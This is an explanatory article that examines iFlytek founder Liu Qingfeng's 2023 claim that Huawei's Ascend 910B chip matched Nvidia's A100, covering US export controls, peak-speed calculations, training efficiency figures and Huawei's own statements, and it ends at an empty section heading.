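# Liu Qingfeng's 2023 claim that Huawei's Ascend chips match Nvidia's A100

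## What Liu Qingfeng said, and why he chose the A100

In late August 2023 Liu Qingfeng, the founder and chairman of the Chinese artificial intelligence company iFlytek, told a gathering of entrepreneurs in Shenzhen that Huawei's AI chips now matched the A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The United States had stopped sales of the A100 to China the previous autumn. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, had been under American sanctions since 2019 and had not announced that its chips had reached this level. If Liu was right, China had a domestic substitute for a chip that the US government considered too powerful to sell to China.

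iFlytek, from Hefei in eastern China, made its name in voice recognition. In May 2023 it released Spark, a large language model: a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, which learns from a great mass of text to answer questions, write and produce computer code. Liu owned 5.54% of the company, according to iFlytek's *2023 年第三季度报告* (2023), its report for the third quarter, and controlled it through a voting agreement with an asset-management company of the University of Science and Technology of China.

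### The remark at the Yabuli forum

Liu was speaking at the summer summit of the Yabuli China Entrepreneurs Forum, which some people regard as China's answer to Davos, according to TechNode. Li (2023), in *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng* for the trade news service JW Insights, gave the dates as 24 to 27 August. Pandaily's *iFLYTEK's Liu Qingfeng* (2023) says the summit opened on the 25th, and The Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Counterattack* dates the claim to the 27th.

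Pandaily printed the longest quotation. In it, Liu said that China had no problem with its algorithms, but that Nvidia had always held back the country's computing power. Chinese companies had trained most of the language models in that year's "Battle of Hundred Models" on Nvidia's chips. Liu then said that "Huawei's GPU capability is now on par with NVIDIA A100". He added that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, cared so much about the matter that three senior Huawei people were working on it at iFlytek.

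Reports describe those three differently. Li called them "three co-chairmen", Pandaily "three directors", and Tom's Hardware (2023) "three board members". "Directors" is more likely to be correct. The Chinese word for a company director (董事) is one character shorter than the word for a chairman (董事长), so a translator could easily confuse them, and Huawei seems unlikely to have sent its entire top leadership to a partner's offices in Hefei.

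Liu tied the chip to a timetable for his own product, Spark, which he admitted still trailed ChatGPT. He said that by 24 October iFlytek would have a model that beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equalled it in English. In the first half of 2024, he said, the company would compete with GPT-4, then the strongest model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

### What an AI chip does

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do far too slowly. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips that drew computer graphics. Huawei calls its accelerators NPUs (neural processing units). Liu said "GPU" for both, which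 caused some confusion later.

Running a finished model for its users is called inference, and one machine with a few accelerators can often do it. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results continually for weeks. A chip that does well at inference may still do poorly in training if its software wastes its speed or the links between chips are too slow.

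An accelerator's peak speed is usually measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations a second. For training, the relevant figure is normally the one for 16-bit numbers (FP16), which is 312 TFLOPS for the A100. KOC's *NVIDIA AI GPU 對手來了* (2023), a Taiwanese report on Liu's speech, gave the chip's speed as 624 TFLOPS, and NVIDIA (2020) advertised 5,000 TFLOPS of "AI performance" for the DGX A100, a computer with eight A100s, or 625 per chip. These doubled figures assume a model in which half the numbers are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not work that way, so 312 is the fair number to use.

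Liu was talking about training. According to Li, Liu said that companies working on their own could manage "only minor tuning and training", and added, "This time, we have basically solved this problem."

### "The same as" or "benchmarked against"

Chinese executives often compare their products with foreign ones using the verb 对标 (*duìbiāo*), which English reports usually translate as "benchmark against". It means to take something as the standard to measure oneself against. A company can use it about a rival it has caught up with or one it is still chasing. If Liu had said only that Huawei's chip was 对标 the A100, he would have committed himself to rather little.

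He seems to have said more than that. KOC reports him saying that Huawei's GPU was already 一樣, "the same", as the A100 in ability, and uses 對標 (the same verb in traditional characters) only for the plan to take on GPT-4 in 2024. Li's English also has "the same". Pandaily similarly describes the chip as "on par" and uses "benchmarking" for the job the three directors had come to do. None of these is a transcript, and there are fewer independent reports than there appear to be, since Tom's Hardware, TechNode and TechSpot (2023) all took the story from one Chinese site, IT Home. Still, the versions agree on the stronger claim, that the chip already matched the A100.

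iFlytek made weaker claims before and after the forum. Yicai (2023) reported that in mid-August, at the launch of Spark's second version, Liu said iFlytek and Huawei were building a cluster (a large group of linked accelerators that work as one computer) to train very large models. He said this system, which was still under construction, was "benchmarked against" the A100. On 19 October the company held a briefing on its third-quarter results. Adminso's *IFlytek executives interpret financial reports* (2023), an English repost of the questions and answers, quotes Jiang Tao, a vice-president and secretary of the board, as saying that Huawei's chip had "basically achieved" benchmarking with the A100. The awkward English is almost certainly a literal translation of 对标, and "basically" weakens the claim further. In the same session, the company also used the phrase for an office machine that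 it sold with Huawei.

iFlytek's other papers show how loosely the verb 对标 can be used. *科大讯飞：Q2 经营逐步恢复，星火大模型带动业务增长* (Feng and Pang, 2023), a brokerage note, described a staff share scheme that required Spark to 对标 ChatGPT 3.5, with the verb defined in brackets as better in Chinese and equal in English. Two years later, iFlytek (2025) told investors that its training efficiency, 对标 the A100, had started at 30 to 50%. Here the verb only identifies what iFlytek was comparing itself with. "The same as" was therefore iFlytek's strongest claim about the chip in 2023, and it was made on stage, while the company used the looser 对标 with investors.

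### A chip without a name

Liu did not say which chip he meant. He also cited no test, and gave no model, number of chips or running time. Only the Asia Business Daily reported anything like a result. It said that training a very large model on Huawei's hardware had taken about as long as on the A100, but it gave no figures and assumed that the chip was the Ascend 910, Huawei's first training chip, from 2019.

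Tom's Hardware knew of the Ascend 910 but inferred from Liu's word "GPU" that he meant a new product, one that Huawei had never confirmed. TechPowerUp's *Huawei AI GPUs Reportedly as Performant as NVIDIA A100* (2023) drew the same inference and noted that Huawei had kept quiet about AI hardware since 2019. Both were right to suspect a newer chip, but the word "GPU" was poor evidence for one because Liu was using it loosely.

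The chip's name came out at the October briefing. Li (2023), in *Chinese AI tech giant iFlytek said Huawei's AI chip Ascend 910B reaches*, reported that iFlytek was using the Ascend 910B and considered it to have reached the A100's benchmark. The 910B is the second generation of Huawei's training chips. It is safe to infer that Liu meant the same chip in August, because the partners, the project and the point of comparison were the same and only eight weeks had passed.

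### Why the A100

Liu did not say why he compared Huawei's chips with the A100. By August 2023 the H100 had replaced it as Nvidia's best chip, and The Asia Business Daily pointed out that several smaller Western firms already had chips in the A100's class. But the A100 was well known, and Yicai called it the most widely used chip for training language models. TechSpot put its price at around $10,000 and said that tens of thousands of them had gone into the supercomputer that trained ChatGPT. That made it a natural comparison for a company promising to catch up with ChatGPT.

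The other reason is American export law. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to any organisation on that list. Li recalled that iFlytek was added in October 2019.

After the listing, Huawei could still have the chips it designed, including the Ascend 910, made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended its control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, where the maker knew that they were destined for Huawei. TSMC's factories depended on American equipment, so it could no longer make Huawei's chips without the US government's permission, and Huawei lost its manufacturer.

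Until 2022, US export controls on chips applied mainly to particular customers. A Chinese company that wasn't on a restricted list could buy as many A100s as it could afford. Around the start of September 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China, and in October it turned the restriction into a general rule based on a chip's properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October and published on the 13th, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making chips.

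A chip fell under the main test if it met two conditions together. One concerned speed. Take the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second and multiply it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on; the limit was 4,800. For the A100 at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4% over the limit. For 16-bit numbers the limit is 300 TFLOPS, so a slightly slower A100 would have passed. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the A100 handles twice as fast (624 × 8 = 4,992). The other condition was how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, excluding memory. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) gives that limit as 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia's link for connecting A100s runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

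So the A100 was slightly above one of the US export limits and level with the other. The officials who set those limits almost certainly had its specifications in mind. The chip still mattered to a speaker from China despite its age, because matching it meant making a domestic equivalent of the least powerful of Nvidia's main training chips that the United States refused to sell to China.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling a chip that met just one. For China it made the A800, an A100 with the same calculating speed but with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. When Liu spoke, most Chinese companies could still legally buy A800s, so the rule limited how well their chips could work in large groups more than how fast each chip could calculate.

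On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that loophole by replacing the old criteria, including the link-speed condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control, so the rule covered the A800, which scored 4,992. According to Export Compliance Daily, even a chip with a score as low as 1,600, below the old limit, could need a licence if its performance per unit of area was high enough. The stated purpose was to stop sales of chips that fell short of the 2022 limits but were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

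iFlytek's results briefing took place two days later, and Jiang's sentence about the 910B was part of an answer to an investor who had asked what the new restrictions would do to Chinese AI.

### What iFlytek stood to gain

Jiang said the restrictions would not affect Spark because the United States had already sanctioned iFlytek. iFlytek had never been able to turn to the A800 as easily as other companies could, and in October 2022 Washington again tightened restrictions on iFlytek, along with 27 other Chinese companies and institutions. Feng and Pang said supply chain pressure was one reason for iFlytek's weak first quarter in 2023. At the launch of a joint computing platform on 24 October, Liu said that when the United States put his company on the Entity List, "my first thought was to consult Huawei on how to ...", according to CMGM's *iFlytek Announces Collaboration with Huawei* (2023).

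By then iFlytek and Huawei were working closely together. At the beginning of 2023 they had started a joint project to write an operator library, the collection of finely tuned routines that run a model's basic calculations on a particular chip. iFlytek's annual report, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), describes a joint team of several hundred people. In mid-August the two companies also launched the Spark all-in-one machine, a computer built on Ascend chips with iFlytek's model installed, for banks, state-owned companies and other customers who wanted to keep their data in-house. Any buyer would ask how it compared with Nvidia's hardware, and Liu's remark in Shenzhen served, among other things, to answer that question.

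Liu and his staff also stood to gain financially from good news about the chip. On 12 August, about two weeks before the speech, iFlytek rewrote the targets of its staff share scheme, and Feng and Pang report that the new ones required the company to train and run its model on Chinese-made computing power. According to Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*, Liu's own holding was worth about 6 billion yuan (about $820 million) at the closing price on 24 October, when the shares were 42% below their June peak.

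The claim could still be true. Unlike most outsiders, iFlytek had its own engineers working on the hardware. It had also publicly promised to use it to build a rival to GPT-4 within a year, so it had reason to find out whether the chips worked. But iFlytek had a large stake in the answer, and Huawei did not support the claim with a data sheet or a test of its own. When a Huawei executive publicly compared the 910B with the A100 in 2024, Silicon UK called the remarks "rare".

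## Equal on paper: the peak speed and memory of the two chips

Huawei kept quiet about the 910B, but its technical documents gave the chip's specifications. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed the documents for both generations of Huawei's training chip and for more than 20 server products that contain them. On peak speed, the documents mostly support Liu's claim. One model in the series, the 910B3, has a stated peak of 313 FP16 TFLOPS, compared with 312 for the A100. But Huawei and Nvidia count operations differently, and some chips in the series are clearly faster or slower than the 910B3.

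### How the two companies arrive at 313 and 312

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations each core can do in one clock tick, multiplied by the number of cores and the number of ticks per second. Reaching it would require every arithmetic unit to be busy at every tick, so real programs always fall short.

An Ascend core has two kinds of arithmetic unit. The matrix unit, which Huawei calls the Cube, multiplies grids of numbers. *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) gives its rate as one multiplication of two 16-by-16 grids per clock cycle. That takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or 8,192 operations. The vector units do simpler operations on long lists of numbers, such as adding two lists together. Training needs both kinds of unit, but the matrix unit does most of the arithmetic.

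CSET's formula allows 8,704 operations per core per tick. The 512 on top of the matrix unit's 8,192 must belong to the two vector units in each core. The 910B3 has 20 active cores and, by CSET's reckoning, a clock speed of 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion ticks per second:

8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion ≈ 313 trillion operations per second

The A100 has more cores, but they are smaller and slower. According to NVIDIA (2020), it has 108, each of which can do 1,024 multiplications with additions (2,048 operations) per tick at 1.41 GHz:

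2,048 × 108 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second

Nvidia's figure of 312 TFLOPS covers only the A100's matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. The chip's other units can do 78 TFLOPS of FP16 work, but Nvidia lists that separately. Huawei's figure includes its vector units. Without them, the 910B3 comes to 295 TFLOPS. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, gives 294.9 for the matrix units of a 20-core 910B. By Nvidia's method, the 910B3 is about 5% slower than the A100, which is still close enough to call the two chips equal in a speech.

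The 313 figure is less well established than CSET's calculation makes it appear. Huawei's documents list the 910B3's clock speed as 1.65 GHz. That would give it the same cores and clock speed as the 910B4, for which Huawei states a peak of only 280. CSET concluded that 1.65 was a mistake, substituted the 910B2's 1.8 GHz, and got 313. Because CSET chose the clock speed that would reproduce Huawei's figure, its formula does not independently confirm that figure. The 294.9 from Xue and colleagues gives the correction some support, since 20 matrix units at 1.8 GHz produce exactly that. For the 910B4, CSET found both 1.5 and 1.65 GHz in the documents and preferred the higher value because it came closer to the stated peak.

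### The answer depends on the model

CSET identified at least four models, from the 910B1 to the 910B4. The table compares three of them with the two versions of the A100 used in eight-chip servers. The Ascend figures are CSET's, except that the row for matrix units leaves out the vector units' share. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's datasheet.

| | 910B1 | 910B3 | 910B4 | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
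|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | 400 | 313 | 280 | 312 | 312 |
| Matrix units alone (TFLOPS) | about 376 | 295 | about 264 | 312 | 312 |
| Memory (GB) | 64 | 64 | 32 | 40 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,555 | 2,039 |

On the stricter count, the 910B1 exceeds the A100 by about 20% and the 910B4 falls short by about 15%. iFlytek named only the series at its October briefing, so its statement could refer to a chip above or below the A100. Huawei's naming adds to the confusion because the first generation includes a different, older chip called the Ascend 910 B, with a space.

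In September 2023, two weeks after Liu's speech, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis still put Huawei among the Chinese companies that would "soon" be able to deliver chips on a par with the A100 (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*). By 9 November, the firm judged that the 910B "lands between the A100 and H100 in performance" (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*).

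On paper, the 910B1 falls between the A100 and the H100, but much closer to the A100. The H100's peak is about 990 TFLOPS, so even the 910B1's stated 400 is only an eighth of the way up from the A100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910B at a third of the H100's computing performance, roughly the same as the A100.

### Memory, links and number formats

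An accelerator keeps the model and its intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the chip. In 16-bit numbers, every billion parameters takes up 2 GB, so a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB. That fits on a 910B3 but not on the version of the A100 with less memory. Training needs several times as much memory because the chip also has to store the corrections to each parameter. A large model can be split into fewer pieces when each chip has more memory.

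Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between this memory and the arithmetic units, matters as much as size, because a chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply numbers has to wait. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) compares chips by dividing peak speed by bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it fetches to stay busy. A lower number is easier to reach. The result is 153 for the 80 GB A100 and 213 for Huawei's first-generation chip. The same calculation gives 184 for the 910B3 (295 TFLOPS divided by 1.6 terabytes a second) and 201 for the 40 GB A100. The 910B3 is therefore better than the 40 GB A100 and worse than the 80 GB version on both memory size and this ratio. The 910B4, with half the 910B3's bandwidth, would need about 330 operations per byte and would wait far more often.

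The 910B also has a 192 MB L2 cache, compared with 40 MB on the A100. All the cores share this on-chip memory. The more data a program can keep there, the less often it has to access the slower HBM.

The links between chips are harder to compare. Nvidia gives 600 gigabytes a second for the A100. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, a page on a third-party specifications site, gives 392 for 910Bs in the same eight-chip server. The page is a weak source, and it also gives the chip 32 cores, which is the first generation's number. If 392 is right, the 910B's links are about a third slower than the A100's and almost level with the A800's, at 400.

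The effect of the slower links depends on how a program divides its work among chips. Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought 400 gigabytes a second was enough for most of the usual ways of splitting a model. They also pointed out that in the largest systems, each H100 had only 50 gigabytes a second for traffic outside its own server. Slower links would therefore hurt the 910B most when the chips within a server have to exchange results constantly, and much less in other cases.

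The 910B added support for BF16, a 16-bit number format that matters for training. The matrix units of the first-generation Ascend handled FP16 and 8-bit integers. FP16 cannot represent anything above 65,504, and values in a large model can exceed that during training and ruin the run. BF16 gives up some precision for a far greater range. The A100 runs BF16 at the same speed as FP16, and *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* lists it among the formats that the 910B's matrix units support. Those units can work with 32-bit numbers too. The A100 also has hardware for 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but language models do not use.

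### The older chip that also matched the A100

Huawei had already reached the A100's level of peak speed with the Ascend 910 in 2019, before the A100 existed, so Liu's 2023 claim was not news if "the same as the A100" meant peak speed. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, put the 910's peak at 256 TFLOPS, within 20% of the A100's, but Huawei sold faster versions. Huawei (2021) advertised a server with eight Ascend 910s and up to 2,560 TFLOPS, or 320 per chip.

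According to CSET, the older chip's performance was similar to the A100's on paper but fell short in practice. CSET gives no measurements, and the evidence from tests is mixed. TechInsights reported that a cluster of 512 Ascend 910s achieved about 90% of the A100's score on MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, when training the image-recognition model ResNet-50. But Huawei had released few results, all obtained with its own software, and ResNet-50 is far smaller than a language model. Chinese scientists who tried the chip on a range of tasks found that it beat the V100, the A100's predecessor, on some of them but had serious shortcomings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Amid US restrictions, research points to new opportunities*.

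CSET mainly wanted to know how much Huawei had improved the chip under sanctions. The best model's stated peak rose from 320 TFLOPS in the first generation to 400 in the second. CSET attributes 40 of the extra 80 to a faster clock, 20 to the second vector unit in each core, and 20 to a change in counting. Huawei had left the vector unit out of the first generation's peak, probably because machine-learning software could not use it, but included both vector units in the second generation's. Counting the vector units in both generations, CSET puts the older chip's peak at 340 TFLOPS and the real improvement at 60.

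The new chip has fewer cores, so the 40 TFLOPS attributed to clock speed must be the net gain after that loss. CSET's figures for the vector units also look too high. It attributes 40 TFLOPS to the added vector unit and the new way of counting combined, but in its own formula the vector units do only 512 of each core's 8,704 operations, or about 24 of the 910B1's 400 TFLOPS. If the old vector unit was as fast as each of the new ones, the change in counting added about 10 TFLOPS, and more of the gain was real than CSET's figures suggest.

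The first generation had 30 to 32 active cores and the 910B has 20 to 25. CSET offers two explanations, both assuming that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made the new chip. Huawei may have kept 32 cores on the chip but had to switch off many that were faulty. Or it may have designed a smaller chip with fewer cores, so that more chips would fit on each silicon wafer. CSET calculated, for example, that removing six cores and changing nothing else would raise the number of chips per wafer from 120 to 131.

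Photographs of the bare silicon do not fit either explanation well. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported that the 910B measures 666 square millimetres, against 456 for the original, but appears to have only 25 cores, fewer than the original. The larger cache must take up some of the extra space, and a less dense manufacturing process may account for more of it. Faulty cores could still explain why some models use only 20 of the 25. But SMIC's difficulties cannot explain every 910B, because TechInsights took one apart and found that TSMC had made it, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024).

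### What a peak speed leaves out

Xue and colleagues found that the 910B reached 259 TFLOPS when multiplying large grids of 16-bit numbers, or 88% of the theoretical peak of its matrix units. So the chip can come close to its speed on paper, at least for the kind of work it does best. The 910B and its successor, the 910C, managed only 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOPS when multiplying a grid by a single list of 32-bit numbers, which takes very little arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. Nvidia's chips also slow down on such work, but the peak figures don't show how much speed either chip loses.

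Training a language model involves a great deal of matrix multiplication, with vector operations in between. The two chips connect their matrix and vector units differently, which the specifications don't show. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025) explains that the 910B's matrix and vector units are separate cores that can exchange data only through the L2 cache or the main memory. Each of the A100's 108 cores contains both kinds of unit, next to a small, fast memory that they share. After a multiplication, the 910B therefore has to move the result farther than the A100 does before its vector units can start on it, and the matrix unit sits idle in the meantime unless the software gives it other work.

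Much therefore depends on the software tools that programs use to run on each chip. Huawei's are called CANN. Nvidia's are called CUDA, which is older and familiar to far more programmers. In its 2026 comparison of the two companies' chips, Epoch AI judged CANN to be far less mature and expected Huawei's chips to do worse in real use than their specifications suggest. The engineers from iFlytek and Huawei who spent 2023 writing an operator library were working on this problem.

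## Equal in use: how fast the 910B trains real models

iFlytek's own later figures suggest that the 910B did not match the A100 in training when Liu said it did. According to iFlytek's *科大讯飞股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), the record of an investor briefing on 22 April 2025, the company began its joint work with Huawei in May 2023 at 30 to 50% of the A100's training efficiency. It had since reached 85 to 95% or more. Liu spoke in Shenzhen only about three months after that work began.

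### Why chips with equal peaks train at different speeds

Engineers usually measure how well a system trains by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. They count the operations that the model needs for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and compare the total with what the chips could do in theory:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

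A common shortcut estimates training computation as six operations per token for every parameter in the model, two to make a prediction and four to work backwards to find the corrections. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each operation separately because the shortcut leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Because teams count operations differently, their MFU figures are only roughly comparable.

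Software alone can more than triple a chip's training speed. *MegaTrain* (2026) compares three programs for training a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A100, a job that needs more memory than the chip has. The chip reached 36, 53 and 128 TFLOPS, or 12%, 17% and 41% of its peak.

A model can run slowly if the chip's software lacks a good operator for one of its basic calculations, because programmers then have to write the routine themselves or assemble it from slower ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues, all at Huawei, wrote in *MindVL* (2025) that CANN covered the core functions but lacked many less common operators. Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA could not use Ascend chips directly, and simple conversions were expensive and lost speed. While training a model that reads images, the team found CANN's convolution operators, which process pictures, so inefficient that it replaced them with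 matrix multiplications.

The software gap has lasted. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) says the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running trained models, still has only some of the features available with CUDA.

Chips also lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu Team on a 135-billion-parameter language model, explains how the team reduced both kinds of waiting. The team trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. It did not name the type of chip, but each had 64 GB of memory, like the larger 910Bs.

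The team divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips, which worked like stations on an assembly line. Each batch of text passes forward along the line to make predictions and then back along it to find the corrections. At the start of each round, the later stations have nothing to do until the first batch reaches them. At the end they finish first and sit idle while the last corrections work their way back to the first station. With *p* stations and *n* batches, the idle share of the time is:

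(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

The Pangu Team's settings work out to 16 batches per round, which gives 7 ÷ 23, or 30%. The team cut this to 6.8% by giving each station six short pieces of the model instead of one long one, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of batches by six (7 ÷ 103).

After this change and some load balancing, MFU was about 43%. The team then merged neighbouring operators, so that intermediate results did not have to travel to memory and back. It also split large multiplications so that the chips could send one piece while calculating the next. These and other improvements raised MFU to more than 52%, so the same hardware did about a fifth more work.

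Huawei's result shows that a large Ascend cluster can train efficiently, at least by 2025 and with Huawei's own engineers in charge. Efficiency also depends on the type of model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of only 30.0% for a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Such a model uses only a few of its parts for each token, and the chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right parts. Nvidia's chips are also less efficient on these models. Using Nvidia's standard software on the H100, He and colleagues measured 23.5% for a mixture-of-experts model and 42 to 49% for conventional ones.

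MFU usually describes a run while it is going well. In a large cluster, some part is always likely to fail, and the whole job may then have to restart from its last saved copy. Even without a major failure, overall progress can be much slower than MFU suggests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports an MFU of 20 to 33% for a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's GH200 chips, but for at least part of the training, progress over the total running time was roughly 30% slower than the sustained speed implied.

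### iFlytek's percentages

Liu and his company have given inconsistent figures for how the 910B compares with Nvidia's chips. In one answer at the April 2025 briefing, iFlytek said that adapting and optimising the 910B had raised its training efficiency from 55 to 85% of the A100's. The range that starts at 30 to 50% comes from another answer at the same briefing. Jiang, in *iFlytek says using local chips in AI models extends development time*, quotes Liu as saying that efficiency had risen to 73% of the A800's, from 25% at the end of the previous year. In November 2025, Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* gave a different pair of figures, 25 and 84%.

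| Source | Compared with | Start | Later | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek, April 2025 | A100 | 30–50%, from May 2023 | 85–95% or more | Training of general and reasoning models |
| iFlytek, April 2025 | A100 | 55% | 85% | Training on the 910B |
| Jiang | A800 | 25%, end of previous year | 73% | Training on the 910B |
| Pandaily, November 2025 | Not stated | 25% | 84% | "Reasoning efficiency" of Spark X1.5 |

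iFlytek did not define "training efficiency". The most natural meaning is throughput: how many tokens a 910B gets through in a day, compared with an A100 training the same model. But the company could also have divided one chip's MFU by the other's. For the 910B3 the difference hardly matters, because its peak is so close to the A100's. A 910B1 has a higher peak, so at 85% of the A100's MFU it would train about as fast as an A100. iFlytek has not said which 910B it used.

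The starting points of 30 to 50% and 55% may come from different models or different months. Liu's 25% is harder to explain. The A800 is an A100 with slower links, so a 910B should do at least as well against it as against an A100, but 25% is lower than either starting point in the April record. If "the previous year" was 2024, the figure also dates from about a year and a half after the joint work began.

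Liu was probably describing a different kind of training. In January 2025 iFlytek released Spark X1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Such models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long answers, a program scores them, and training favours the approaches that scored well. The chips therefore have to switch between inference and training, and routines tuned for ordinary training solve only part of the problem. iFlytek said in its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), that it had overcome the problem of training efficiency in this kind of learning. This explanation isn't perfect, because iFlytek had said in April that its 85 to 95% figure covered reasoning models as well.

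Pandaily's figures also start at 25%, so they may continue the series that Jiang reported. They may equally have nothing to do with training, because "reasoning efficiency" could be a translation of 推理, which means both "reasoning" and "inference".

Whatever the exact definitions, iFlytek put the 910B behind the A100 at the start of all these comparisons. It gave no figure for August 2023, but for Liu to have been right about training in general, his engineers would have had to close the whole gap in about three months. Nearly two years after they started, the company was still putting the figure at 85 to 95% or more. The 910B may have matched the A100 on a particular model or test by August 2023, but "the same" was almost certainly untrue of training in general.

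iFlytek has admitted that the chips cost it time. The company told investors that its models came out two to three months later than the industry's best because the software for Chinese chips was weaker and it had to do the adaptation itself. Jiang reports a delay of three months and Liu's explanation that development took more computing resources than it would have on Nvidia's chips. Among the problems that iFlytek says it solved with Huawei are connecting 10,000 chips at high speed, hiding communication behind calculation, and improving operators. It also said that Spark's training used 95% of the available network bandwidth, compared with the 93% reported by DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. That compares how fully each company used its own network and leaves open how fast the network was.

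At the same briefing, the company said the 910B did not support training in FP8, an 8-bit number format that takes up half the memory of FP16 and that newer chips can process about twice as fast. The chip also could not yet run DualPipe, DeepSeek's method for overlapping calculation and communication. The A100 has no FP8 hardware either, so the lack of FP8 support does not count against Liu's comparison, but it meant iFlytek could not copy one of the main ways companies with newer Nvidia chips were making training cheaper.

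### What 10,000 chips could do

The percentages matter most in large clusters. If they mean throughput per chip, 10,000 910Bs would match 3,000 to 5,000 A100s at 30 to 50%, and 8,500 at 85%. A training run that takes a month on 10,000 A100s would take about 2 to 3.3 months on 10,000 910Bs at 30 to 50%, and about five weeks at 85%.

When Liu spoke in August, iFlytek did not have such a cluster in service. Feixing One, with about 10,000 Chinese-made chips, opened on 24 October 2023, eight weeks after the Yabuli forum. iFlytek released Spark V3.0 the same day. The first Spark model that iFlytek says it trained on a wholly Chinese platform was V3.5, released on 30 January 2024. Liu's claim must therefore have relied on smaller tests.

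V3.5 did prove that Feixing One worked. iFlytek described it as a model on the scale of 100 billion parameters and said that it beat GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's best model at the time, in language understanding and mathematics. But its release date reveals little about efficiency. Suppose that V3.5 had exactly 100 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, a number iFlytek did not publish. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take:

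6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose also that A100s would have run at an MFU of 40% and the 910Bs reached only 30% of that, or 12%. With a peak of 313 TFLOPS each, 10,000 910Bs would have finished in about 37 days. iFlytek had 98 days between the opening of the cluster and the release, so a cluster much slower than one built from A100s could have met the release date. In its annual report for 2023, iFlytek said it was still training a larger model to compete with GPT-4.

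### Huawei's figures

In June 2024 Wang Tao, the chief operating officer of a Huawei innovation centre in Jiangsu province, told a semiconductor conference in Nanjing that the 910B delivered 80% of the A100's performance in some tests of training large language models and beat it by 20% in others, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*. He saw "not much difference" between the two in training.

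TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive* (2024) reports the talk differently. In its version, Ascend chips were up to 1.1 times as efficient as the A100 at training models such as Meta's Llama, and the range of 0.8 to 1.2 described what companies such as iFlytek had achieved with Huawei's 10,000-chip clusters.

The difference matters because a result from a working cluster would be much stronger evidence than one from a selected test. If TMTPost is right, some Huawei customers were getting more from the 910B in mid-2024 than iFlytek claimed to get the following April, when its clearest figure was 85%. Neither report gives the model sizes, the number of chips in each test or the software used with the Nvidia chips. The 0.8 at the bottom of the range is notable because Wang's job was to promote Huawei's chips.

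### Tests by outsiders

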